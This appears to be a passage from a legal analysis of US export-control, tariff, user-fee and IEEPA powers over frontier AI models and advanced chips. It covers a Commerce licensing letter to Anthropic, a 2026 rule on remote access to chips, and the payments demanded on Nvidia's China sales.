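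The advisory opinions that protect cloud companies don't fully refute this argument either. BIS told those companies that the customer, not the provider, exports the data the customer creates with rented computers. But much of the content of Fable's answers comes from Anthropic's model, so a court could reasonably treat Anthropic as the sender.

Still, the argument covers only some of a model's answers. The regulations do not cover answers that repeat published information. The control list covers some hacking tools and the technology to develop them, but it makes exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents, which many legitimate users of such a model are doing. Mayer Brown objects that Commerce never identified the items that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. That objection is weaker than it looks, because an end-use control can apply to technology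 that is not on the list. The more serious problem is that Commerce required a licence for the models themselves, so even a request to proofread a letter was covered, along with every other conversation with them.

Commerce would have to defend that breadth as a precaution. It could argue that Anthropic's filters had failed, that nobody could know which conversations would produce something dangerous, and that the only safe course was to stop them all. So the dispute over the safeguards might matter in court after all. If the gap in them was as narrow as Anthropic maintained, a ban on all foreign use would be very hard to justify as a way of controlling a few kinds of answer.

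### Access through an online interface

The letter seems to have relied on the remaining theory, that letting a foreign person use the model is itself an export or a release. BIS had taken the opposite position on similar services for seventeen years.

In reply to a company's enquiry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity for customers to store data or run programs was not subject to the regulations. DeButts (2014), summarising the cloud opinions for technology lawyers, adds the condition that the provider must not itself export controlled software or technology. In 2011 BIS extended the reasoning to the provider's own staff, concluding that a cloud company needed no deemed-export licences for foreign technicians who could access customers' controlled data.

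The 2014 opinion is the closest to Anthropic's situation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) considered an online store whose customers used a program, with all its features, without downloading it. BIS found "no export of software", according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Using Fable through a web page is difficult to distinguish from using that store's program.

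Government lawyers would answer, as Latham & Watkins does, that the opinions concern particular facts and were never meant as a complete set of rules. Advisory opinions are also not statutes, and an agency may change its position. But BIS had left all three opinions on its website while an industry relied on them, and a letter to one company on a Friday evening is poor notice that they no longer apply.

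The regulations support the same conclusion. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. A Fable user sees an answer on a screen, but not the weights, source code or network design. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that if showing the user that answer is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

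Commerce's best reply rests on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of what the model can do, access gradually transfers something very like the technology, even though the weights are never transferred.

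The Harvard essay compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled person can work back from object code to something like the source code, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is good but imperfect, because companies routinely use distillation, and it may transfer more of what is valuable than laboriously reconstructing source code would. Even so, the risk of distillation supports a narrower control than the one Commerce imposed. It could justify licences for customers who send millions of automated queries, or for companies in particular countries. It does not show that a Canadian who asks Fable for help with a spreadsheet has received Anthropic's technology.

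The government might also try to use the regulations' rule on "access information". According to Latham & Watkins, a company can store encrypted technology abroad without exporting it if it meets certain security conditions, but giving a foreign person the password or decryption key is an export. An Anthropic account also has a password, but a Fable password only lets its holder put questions to the model, while the password to an encrypted file lets its holder read the technology.

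ECRA defines "export" by listing what the word "includes", so the list may not be complete. A judge who took the security threat seriously could read the definition to cover remote use. But after *Loper Bright*, the government would have to persuade the judge that remote use is an export.

### The bill that would settle the question

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the transactions that BIS can license. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it was still pending in the Senate at the end of June. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a covered item over a network from a different location than the item, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Foreign use of Fable would fit that definition well. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying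 which items and users need a licence.

Anthropic's defenders can argue that 369 members would not have voted to give BIS a power it already had. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both draw this inference. Dave McCormick, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, supports it in a statement about foreign access to advanced chips, which said that BIS "has no authority to require a license". But John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman who supported the bill, said it "makes it clear" that export-control law covers cloud computing, which sounds more like clarifying an existing power.

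Courts are rightly wary of reading an older law through a bill that Congress has not enacted, because legislators sometimes vote for a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and because ECRA's meaning depends on what Congress enacted in 2018. The bill is some evidence against the letter's position, but the 2014 opinion and the definition of "release" are better evidence. An earlier version also passed the House, in September 2024, but failed in the Senate. The current bill will expire if the Senate has not passed it when this Congress ends in January 2027.

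### The two authorities that Commerce cited

Even if access were an export, Commerce would still need a valid licence requirement. Commerce cited one provision of ECRA and one provision of the regulations.

A provision of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), requires the Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It helps the government more than critics of the letter tend to admit, because it allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. Congress therefore had something like an is-informed letter in mind for new technologies that BIS has not yet put on the control list.

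The power applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. Several agencies take part, and they must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and how a control would affect American research. The public must also have a period to comment. In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on a list of candidate technologies that included artificial intelligence. That request asked whether some part of a whole field might deserve controls and did not identify the two commercial models, which did not yet exist, although the government could present it as the start of the process. Unless Commerce had done more than it disclosed, the lack of a specific identification is a substantial weakness.

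Section 4817 also has a limit that the Harvard essay overlooks. The section expressly forbids the Secretary to use it to control technology that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) exempts, and IEEPA protects trade in "informational materials". The essay says the export regulations lack this restriction, which is generally true but not for controls issued under section 4817. By citing this section, Commerce gave challengers an argument they would not otherwise have had.

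The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in a listed country such as China, Russia or Venezuela. Commerce used it to require licences for foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown describes as unprecedented.

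Commerce could reasonably defend the wider scope because the regulation covers the risk of diversion, so the first recipient does not have to be in a listed country. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account in Canada or pay a Canadian to do it. But the officer could just as easily pay an American, and the letter did not restrict American users. It also covered a British researcher working inside Anthropic, where the company could supervise the work. Commerce apparently did not explain which military-intelligence uses concerned it, so a court would have little basis for connecting the stated risk to the people affected.

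Commerce had a better tool for the narrower problem of use by foreign military-intelligence services. ECRA also lets the government control what Americans do to support those services, and BIS's regulations under that power cover services as well as goods. BIS can notify a company that it needs a licence for such support, without having to show that anything has left the country. A letter of this kind could have required Anthropic to keep foreign military-intelligence services, and customers likely to be working for them, off its models. It could not plausibly have covered everyone who isn't a US citizen or permanent resident.

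Rozenshtein is right that the framework was plausible, in that export-control law is relevant to frontier models, but he adds that it is far from clear that remote use is an export. A court would probably uphold a control on model weights, and might uphold one on answers that contain controlled technical information. Commerce's letter, as written, would probably have failed because it depended on treating all use of the models as an export and on stretching a provision about a few countries to cover the whole world.

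Commerce could do better next time by publishing a rule with technical criteria. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, the control list's holding category for items that BIS has not yet classified. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. Every developer could see from an entry there which models the government was worried about, and the entry would avoid singling out one company. It would not solve the problem of access, since there is no export until the listed model itself is sent somewhere.

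### Licensing the chips instead

A BIS interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. The rule doesn't depend on treating the rental as an export.

The rule closes a gap in the chip controls. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers such companies' subsidiaries in other countries, as BIS confirmed in May. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips for its own data centre and rent them to a Chinese laboratory, which would never take delivery of them.

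Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in those countries. This applies wherever the data centre is and whether or not the customer deals with it directly. BIS decides applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its customers, are exempt.

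Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. For each chip, this is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers that the chip works with. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is less than one per cent of the roughly 100,000 H100s in a cluster that Biden's order would have covered. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company below the threshold can therefore do useful research and serve customers, but it can't train a frontier model of that size in a reasonable time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS adds together the chips in data centres that share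 work through a network. Otherwise an operator could avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster into small ones.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Chips for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. Finally, the rule repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control-list entry for model weights. BIS can still control the weights of an unpublished model through an end-use rule or a letter.

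### Why the chip rule is easier to defend

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which is fair as to its core. A chip is a physical object on the control list, and it is shipped across a border. BIS requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with the chip, which is an ordinary use of export-control law. BIS can likewise refuse to license a machine tool because the buyer will use it to make missile parts for somebody else, and nobody thinks this makes the missile parts American exports.

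The rule can also coexist with the advisory opinions because the licence is for the chip, so BIS can still hold that renting out computing power is not an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule materially narrows the protection for cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

A challenger would argue that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is doing indirectly what Congress has not allowed it to do directly, and would quote McCormick's statement that BIS has no authority over remote access to chips. BIS's own announcement of the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), lends some support to this argument by presenting the aim as bringing controls on remote access into line with controls on shipment. But an agency may use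 an existing power to address a problem it could not regulate directly, provided it stays within the terms of that power, and ECRA has always allowed the government to consider end uses and end users.

According to the same announcement, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ECRA gives many of its powers to the Secretary of Commerce, so a challenger might argue that Commerce never exercised its own judgement. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because Commerce issued the rule and a president may coordinate the departments that answer to the White House.

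Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, and some never enter the United States. BIS claims authority over them because they are made with American technology and equipment. Morrison Foerster notes that under the November rule, BIS still claims this authority over advanced chips worldwide. A foreign data centre might dispute the claim, but BIS has made it about some foreign-made products of American technology for decades, and Congress knew that when it passed ECRA in 2018.

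The rule is much more vulnerable where no chip moves. Suppose a data centre in Johor lawfully bought its chips in 2025 for local customers and takes on a large Chinese customer in 2027. BIS says the operator then needs a licence for an in-country transfer. ECRA defines that term as a change in the item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so BIS has a textual basis. The operator would answer that its end use was always renting out computing power and that it is still the user of the chips. Both readings are reasonable, but BIS's is perhaps a little stronger, since it would be strange if switching from serving local banks to training Chinese military models did not count as a change in use.

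BIS's legal position is weakest for data centres that already served large Chinese customers before 19 November. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If they keep using the same chips to do the same work for the same customers, it is hard to identify any export, reexport or change of use. The wording of the threat suggests that BIS may know this. It can refuse to let those companies buy more chips, which would hurt them badly, without proving that they broke the law by keeping an old contract. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

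Data centres in the United States are also a problem. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia from an American owner, the chips have not left the country, so section 744.24 appears not to apply. Latham & Watkins explains that the earlier chip controls generally did not restrict this kind of access either. BIS would have to claim again, as Commerce did in June, that remote use is an export, or wait for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

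## Taking a share of chip sales: fees, taxes and export licences

The Commerce Department's chip controls make permission to sell to China very valuable, and since August 2025 the Trump administration has twice tried to collect money for it. The administration first reached an informal understanding that chipmakers would pay 15% of their revenue from those sales, but Nvidia, the largest of them, says it never paid. It then imposed a 25% tariff, which is much easier to enforce and somewhat easier to defend legally.

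### From an understanding to a tariff

In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that the payment was an add-on to a trade truce with China and an "opportunity to raise government revenue".

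There is little official record of these terms. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to Congress under oath on 2 December 2026 that the administration had "expressed an intent or expectation" of receiving the 15%. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* reports that Teter had replied that Nvidia would not pay, because there was "no regulation, no statute". Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20 chips under the August licences, so the government's share would have been about $9 million.

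The 25% terms came in December 2025 and covered the H200, a much more capable chip. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, reported testimony by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Trump first demanded 50%, Huang suggested 15% and Trump then decided on 25%. This time the administration found a legal form for the charge, a tariff. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who heard Teter's evidence, said officials devised it after Teter had warned that a direct payment had no legal basis, according to The Intellectualist (2026), in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*. Meeks is a political opponent, but the order of events fits what Teter said.

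The tariff works together with the licences. H200 chips are made in Taiwan and would normally go straight to the customer, but the licences require them to pass through the United States for inspection first. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), a proclamation Trump signed on 14 January 2026, puts a 25% duty on certain advanced chips when they enter the country. It relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security.

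The same proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, public bodies and most other domestic uses. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, therefore describes the duty as one on chips "not intended for use in the United States".

The Commerce Secretary had to report on the chip market by 1 July 2026 so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. In mid-November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) still gave the tariff rate as 25%. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would mean about $600 million in duty if customs officers valued the chips at their sale price. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them without explaining why, and Beijing has restricted the imports. Licence records released on 19 November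 with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show that Commerce had approved nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese buyers, but far fewer seem to have reached them.

### ECRA's ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for an export licence (50 U.S.C. 4815(c)). This is the simplest and probably the best objection to the 15% share.

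Government lawyers could reply that the 15% was a share of sales made after BIS had granted the licence, not a charge for considering the application. But that reading would mean Congress barred BIS from charging $500 to cover its paperwork while letting it charge $150 million for approval. It is hard to imagine a judge accepting this, especially since the words "in connection with" are so broad.

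Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the tariff breaks the same rule because it only moves the payment from licensing to customs. This argument is weaker, because customs collects the duty under a different statute and ECRA does not forbid Congress or the president to tax goods that also need a licence. Dong would reply that these chips enter the country only because the licence requires it. That is true, but it is a bigger problem for the tariff under the Constitution than under ECRA.

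### What separates a fee from a tax

An agency that wants to charge for its services usually relies on 31 U.S.C. 9701, a general user-fee law from the early 1950s. It lets the head of an agency issue a regulation setting a fair charge for a service or "thing of value". The charge must take account of the government's costs, the value to the recipient and the public interest. This law cannot justify the 15% charge, because Commerce never issued a regulation and section 9701 does not override any other statute that prohibits a charge.

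Courts have read the user-fee law narrowly, so the words "value to the recipient" probably do not let the government charge Nvidia billions just because access to China is worth that much to the company. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court considered a Federal Communications Commission charge on cable companies of 30 cents a year per subscriber, meant to recover what the commission spent on regulating the whole industry. The Court explained that a fee normally goes with a voluntary act, such as applying for permission to run a broadcast station, and pays for a benefit that the rest of society does not share. A tax can ignore benefits and be based on ability to pay, and only Congress can decide to impose one. The Court therefore read the law as covering only fees. In later cases, the federal appeals court in Washington tied the permissible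 charge to the agency's cost of providing the service, not to what the recipient could earn from it.

After *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), it matters less whether a payment is called a fee or a tax. Congress had told the Secretary of Transportation to charge pipeline operators for the cost of federal safety programmes, and capped the total at 105% of what it appropriated for them. A pipeline company argued that the charge was a tax and that Congress had to give stricter instructions when it delegated the power to tax. The Court unanimously disagreed, and it took the same approach to a telephone levy in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). But the Court also held in *Skinner* that Congress must clearly show that it intends to let an agency charge companies for costs that do not directly benefit them. Calling a payment a fee, a tax or a revenue share therefore does not help a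 president who cannot point to an act of Congress that authorises it.

Even Congress may be unable to authorise a charge on exports, because the Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported ..." The government may still charge exporters for services, but the fee has to match the exporter's use of the service fairly closely. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously held that exporters did not have to pay a harbour maintenance charge that Congress had enacted to fund work such as dredging. The charge was 0.125% of the cargo's value, which is not a reliable measure of how much an exporter uses the harbour.

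### A billion-dollar sale

Suppose that Nvidia sells $1 billion of H200 chips to a Chinese company:

$1,000,000,000 × 25% = $250,000,000

BIS does not seem to publish the cost of reviewing one application. Peter Harrell, a former Biden official, looked for a precedent and found only a defence-export review fee of a few thousand dollars, according to TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025). A more generous estimate would have 20 officials from several agencies spend 100 hours each on the application, at $150 an hour:

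20 × 100 × $150 = $300,000

The government's share would be more than 800 times that, and it would rise with the size of the order. If the customer doubled the order on the same application, Nvidia would owe $500 million, while the officials would do hardly any more work. This charge fails the cost test under the user-fee law, and it fails the matching test in *United States Shoe* for the same reason the harbour charge did. The harbour charge on this sale would have been $1.25 million, one two-hundredth of the 25% share.

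*Skinner* then requires a clear authorisation from Congress. There is none for the 15%. For the 25%, the only candidate is section 232.

### "The companies agreed to it"

The government's obvious defence of the 15% is that nobody forced the chipmakers to accept it. People may give money to the United States, and the Treasury has accounts for such gifts. Nvidia refused to pay and apparently kept its licences, which gives this defence some support.

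In remarks that Dong quotes, however, Trump said that he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something" in return for allowing the sales. A payment for something that only the government can grant is not much like a gift. The companies' consent also does little to avoid ECRA's ban, because Congress banned fees for licence applicants even though they always apply voluntarily.

The government has a better answer to the constitutional objection, because the H20s went to China from Taiwan and so were arguably never "exported from any State". Dong concedes that some cases support this reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the point. The Export Clause might therefore allow the 15% charge, but it would still be an unlawful fee under ECRA.

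### "It is a tariff on imports"

The tariff is a much more serious defence. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), a case about licence fees on imported oil, the Supreme Court held that section 232 lets a president charge for imports as well as limit their quantity. Courts have since given presidents wide discretion in deciding which imports threaten national security. *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the 2026 tariff case, concerned a different statute.

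It is hard to connect this duty to the national security threat. The proclamation rests on a finding that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs and depends on foreign suppliers for the rest, yet it exempts nearly all the chips that Americans use. The duty falls on chips that stay just long enough for testing before going elsewhere. They enter the country only because the government requires it to, which is odd if importing them threatens national security.

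Government lawyers could answer that the proclamation describes a plan in phases, with negotiations now and perhaps much broader tariffs later, and that the president may start with a narrow measure. They could add that chips bound for China use up factory capacity that American buyers need. A deferential court might accept these arguments. But in *Algonquin* the Court warned that section 232 does not authorise every measure with a remote effect on imports. Trump, as quoted by Dong, also described the scheme in terms of revenue, saying that the country gets a quarter of the chips' dollar value.

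The Export Clause is a bigger problem. The administration could use its tariff statute only on imports, so it had the chips brought into the United States. But the chips then have to leave again for China, which makes them exports from an American state. Routing them through the country therefore triggers the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which the H20 sales may have escaped.

The government would rely on *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), in which the Court upheld a tax on cheese that a manufacturer had made for export, because the tax applied to all cheese of that kind, wherever it went. Import duties likewise apply to some goods that later leave the country. The government often refunds the duty on those goods (a refund called drawback), but importers have no constitutional right to it. The proclamation rules out drawback, which looks suspicious for goods in transit, though other section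 232 tariffs have ruled it out too.

The exemptions undermine the comparison with *Cornell*. An importer owes nothing on an H200 that goes to a data centre in Ohio but owes 25% on an identical chip that goes on to Shenzhen. In *Thames & Mersey* (1915), which Dong cites, the Court struck down a stamp tax on insurance for export voyages because in practice it taxed the act of exporting. If a court reached this question, the challengers would probably win, although no earlier case involved an import duty structured quite like this one. Congress could repeal ECRA's ban on fees and expressly authorise a revenue share, but it could not change the Export Clause by statute.

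### Why the payer may not sue

Legal experts pointed out the constitutional problem within days of the August 2025 announcement, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it was unclear who might bring a challenge. The chipmakers have the most obvious claim, but their interest in selling to China gives them a strong reason not to sue. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress that access to China was "a big gift" and estimated the market at about $100 billion a year.

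On the $1 billion sale, Nvidia keeps $750 million if it pays. If it sues and wins, it might keep the whole $1 billion, but it might also lose the licence, because the administration agreed to the sales on the understanding that it would be paid. Leaving aside the cost of making the chips, suing is worthwhile only if Nvidia thinks the licence has more than a 75% chance of surviving. Nvidia also needs the goodwill of the officials who will decide its next application. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that a senior Commerce official asked Teter to help work out the licence terms.

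Nvidia resisted the 15% privately, by not paying. It could do that while the demand had no legal form, but an importer that refuses to pay a tariff can't get its goods through customs. Huang has said that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25% on its newer Blackwell chips.

Chinese buyers bear part of the cost, but they want the chips as much as Nvidia wants to sell them. Dong suggests other plaintiffs, such as cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, American buyers who face higher prices, and states that collect less tax on Nvidia's reduced profits. They would have to prove an injury that a court could remedy. Some also depend on the administration for their own licences and contracts.

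### Could fees pay for testing AI models?

Under the same rules, fees could provide modest funding for voluntary testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If a developer asks for a test and gets useful results, the general user-fee law probably lets the Commerce Department charge for it. A $2 million charge for a test that costs $2 million would be easy to defend, but a charge of 0.1% of the developer's revenue would not, because revenue has little to do with the cost of the test.

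An agency that charges fees under section 9701 must normally pay them into the Treasury and cannot spend them until Congress appropriates the money. CAISI may be able to avoid this. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has its own statutory power to charge companies for services such as calibrating instruments, and to return the money to the fund that paid for the work. Federal laboratories can also accept money from companies under cooperative research agreements. CAISI could use either route without a new statute, but only if a developer were willing. A testing body that depends on payments from the companies it tests may also find it hard to give them unfavourable results.

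A compulsory levy on all frontier developers would need an act of Congress. Much of the benefit of testing goes to the public, and under *Skinner* agencies cannot pass the cost of public benefits on to companies without clear authority. Developers also don't need a federal certificate to release a model, so the government can't charge them for issuing one. When the Food and Drug Administration wanted drug companies to help pay for its reviews, Congress passed a statute in 1992 that set up the fees and let the agency spend them.

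## Using emergency economic powers: IEEPA

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the statute behind most American sanctions. It lets the president block or regulate a wide range of dealings with foreigners, including services and investments, so the government doesn't have to show that anything was exported. Presidents have used or tried to use it against foreign technology suppliers, foreign customers of American cloud companies, and Americans who invest in Chinese AI. It is much less useful against an American developer that releases a model at home, and an exemption for "informational materials" may protect some foreign models too.

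### From a foreign threat to a binding order

To use IEEPA, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes at least in substantial part from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. Judges have generally refused to second-guess such declarations. But the president may use IEEPA only against the threat that the declaration describes, so an emergency declared over foreign hacking would not support an order about AI and unemployment.

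The order must then deal with a transaction that the statute covers. IEEPA lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit the use, transfer, import or export of property, among other dealings, if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in that property. "Interest" is a broad term, and the Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions, treats contracts and services as property, but the interest must still be foreign. When the Supreme Court held in 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that Congress meant the Act for controlling or freezing property transactions "where a foreign interest is involved", according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

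An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end one sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. Renewal takes little effort. The White House's *Notice of May 11, 2026* extended a technology emergency into its eighth year in two short paragraphs. Congress had hoped for stricter limits. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), it passed IEEPA and the National Emergencies Act after investigators discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years.

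### Foreign customers and domestic releases

Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to get reports from American developers. It relied instead on IEEPA to get reports about foreigners who rent American computers to train large models, as the White House (2023) told Congress.

IEEPA requires a foreign interest. If a Chinese company rents servers in Virginia, its interest in the rental contract brings the deal under IEEPA, even though no chip leaves the country. On this point IEEPA reaches further than export-control law. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, American sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services".

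Suppose a developer in San Francisco releases a model to customers in Ohio. The government could argue that foreign criminals will misuse the model, which might make the threat foreign but would not give any foreigner an interest in the sale. The government might also point to a foreign shareholder, such as a Japanese fund that owns a tenth of the developer. The fund has an interest in the developer's shares, but it does not own the model or take part in the sale. A court that accepted this shareholder argument would let the president regulate almost any large American company, since nearly all have some foreign shareholders. A more realistic option would be to restrict only the developer's foreign customers.

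The Harvard essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June letter than export-control law. One of its reasons is that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is-informed" letter. This is the government's smallest problem, because a president can address an IEEPA order to a single company. The essay's point about informational materials is more serious.

### The technology supply-chain order

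The emergency that Trump renewed in May 2026 dates from Executive Order 13873, which he signed on 15 May 2019. The order lets the Secretary of Commerce prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing or using information and communications technology if someone under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction designed, made or supplied it. The transaction must also pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce's list of foreign adversaries includes China and Russia.

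Commerce can act against one supplier or a whole class of products. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, and in January 2025 it issued a rule against certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software in internet-connected cars. An AI model is also software that runs inside other people's systems, so the order's terms can cover a Chinese model. As the Harvard essay points out, they do not cover an American one, because the order applies to technology from foreign adversaries.

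The emergency now runs until May 2027. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Commerce has weighed supply-chain restrictions on Chinese models. It does not appear to have imposed any under this order.

### Identifying foreign customers of cloud companies

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump ordered Commerce to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers under false names. Biden's 2023 order added a requirement that these companies report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) explains that Commerce proposed a single rule on 29 January 2024 to implement both orders.

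Under the proposal, cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to check each foreign customer's identity and report large training runs. Beyond these requirements, the Secretary could have banned or set conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions, as Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) noted.

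IEEPA is a good basis for most of this. The Act expressly lets the president require records and reports about the transactions it covers, so Commerce would not need to present the reports as a study of the defence industry, which is how it presented them in its DPA proposal. A cloud company would have to ask its American customers some questions to find out which customers were foreign, but banks have done the same for years to comply with sanctions.

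The weaker point is how many models the rule would cover. The underlying emergency, which President Barack Obama declared in 2015, concerns malicious cyber activity from abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model, with the technical details left to the Secretary. A report on a Chinese company training a strong coding model clearly relates to hacking, but Commerce would have to explain how a foreign hospital training a large model to read X-rays relates to the emergency.

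AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the specific instruction about AI training but left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce could therefore still finish the identity checks, but it would be wise to get a new order before demanding reports on training runs. The November 2026 chip rule serves part of the same purpose for data centres abroad.

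### Limits on investment in Chinese AI

American venture capitalists give young companies contacts, advice and help with hiring as well as money. Biden's Executive Order 14105 of 9 August 2023 declared an emergency over how China could use such help in military and surveillance technology. The Treasury's rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, bans some investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI, and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that officials do not review each deal. Investors have to work out for themselves which deals the rule covers.

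For AI, the answer depends on what the Chinese company's model is for and how much computation went into training it. The rule bans investment in the developer of a model that used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's AI order. Above 10^23 operations, the investor must notify the Treasury. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

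6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^23 operations

An American fund could invest in that developer if it filed the notice, but not in the developer of a 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, because that model would be well above the 10^25 limit. The rules also ban investment in developers of models designed for military use or mass surveillance, whatever the model's size.

The rule is hard to fault as a use of IEEPA. A share in a Chinese company is clearly property in which a foreigner has an interest, and buying one is more than an exchange of information. The rule is also modest in practice. The US Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

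### What Congress wrote into statute

On 18 December 2025, Trump signed the annual defence policy act for fiscal 2026, which includes the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. Congress gave the Treasury its own power to run an outbound investment programme, rather than simply turning Biden's order or the Treasury rule into law. It named artificial intelligence among the technologies covered and left most of the detail to regulations. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the existing rule did not change at once.

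Section 8521 puts the programme in a new Title VIII of the DPA. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the Treasury "may" prohibit investments in the listed technologies but "shall" issue rules requiring investors to report them. The rules are due 450 days after enactment, on 13 March 2027. Congress also extended the programme, which already covered China, to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

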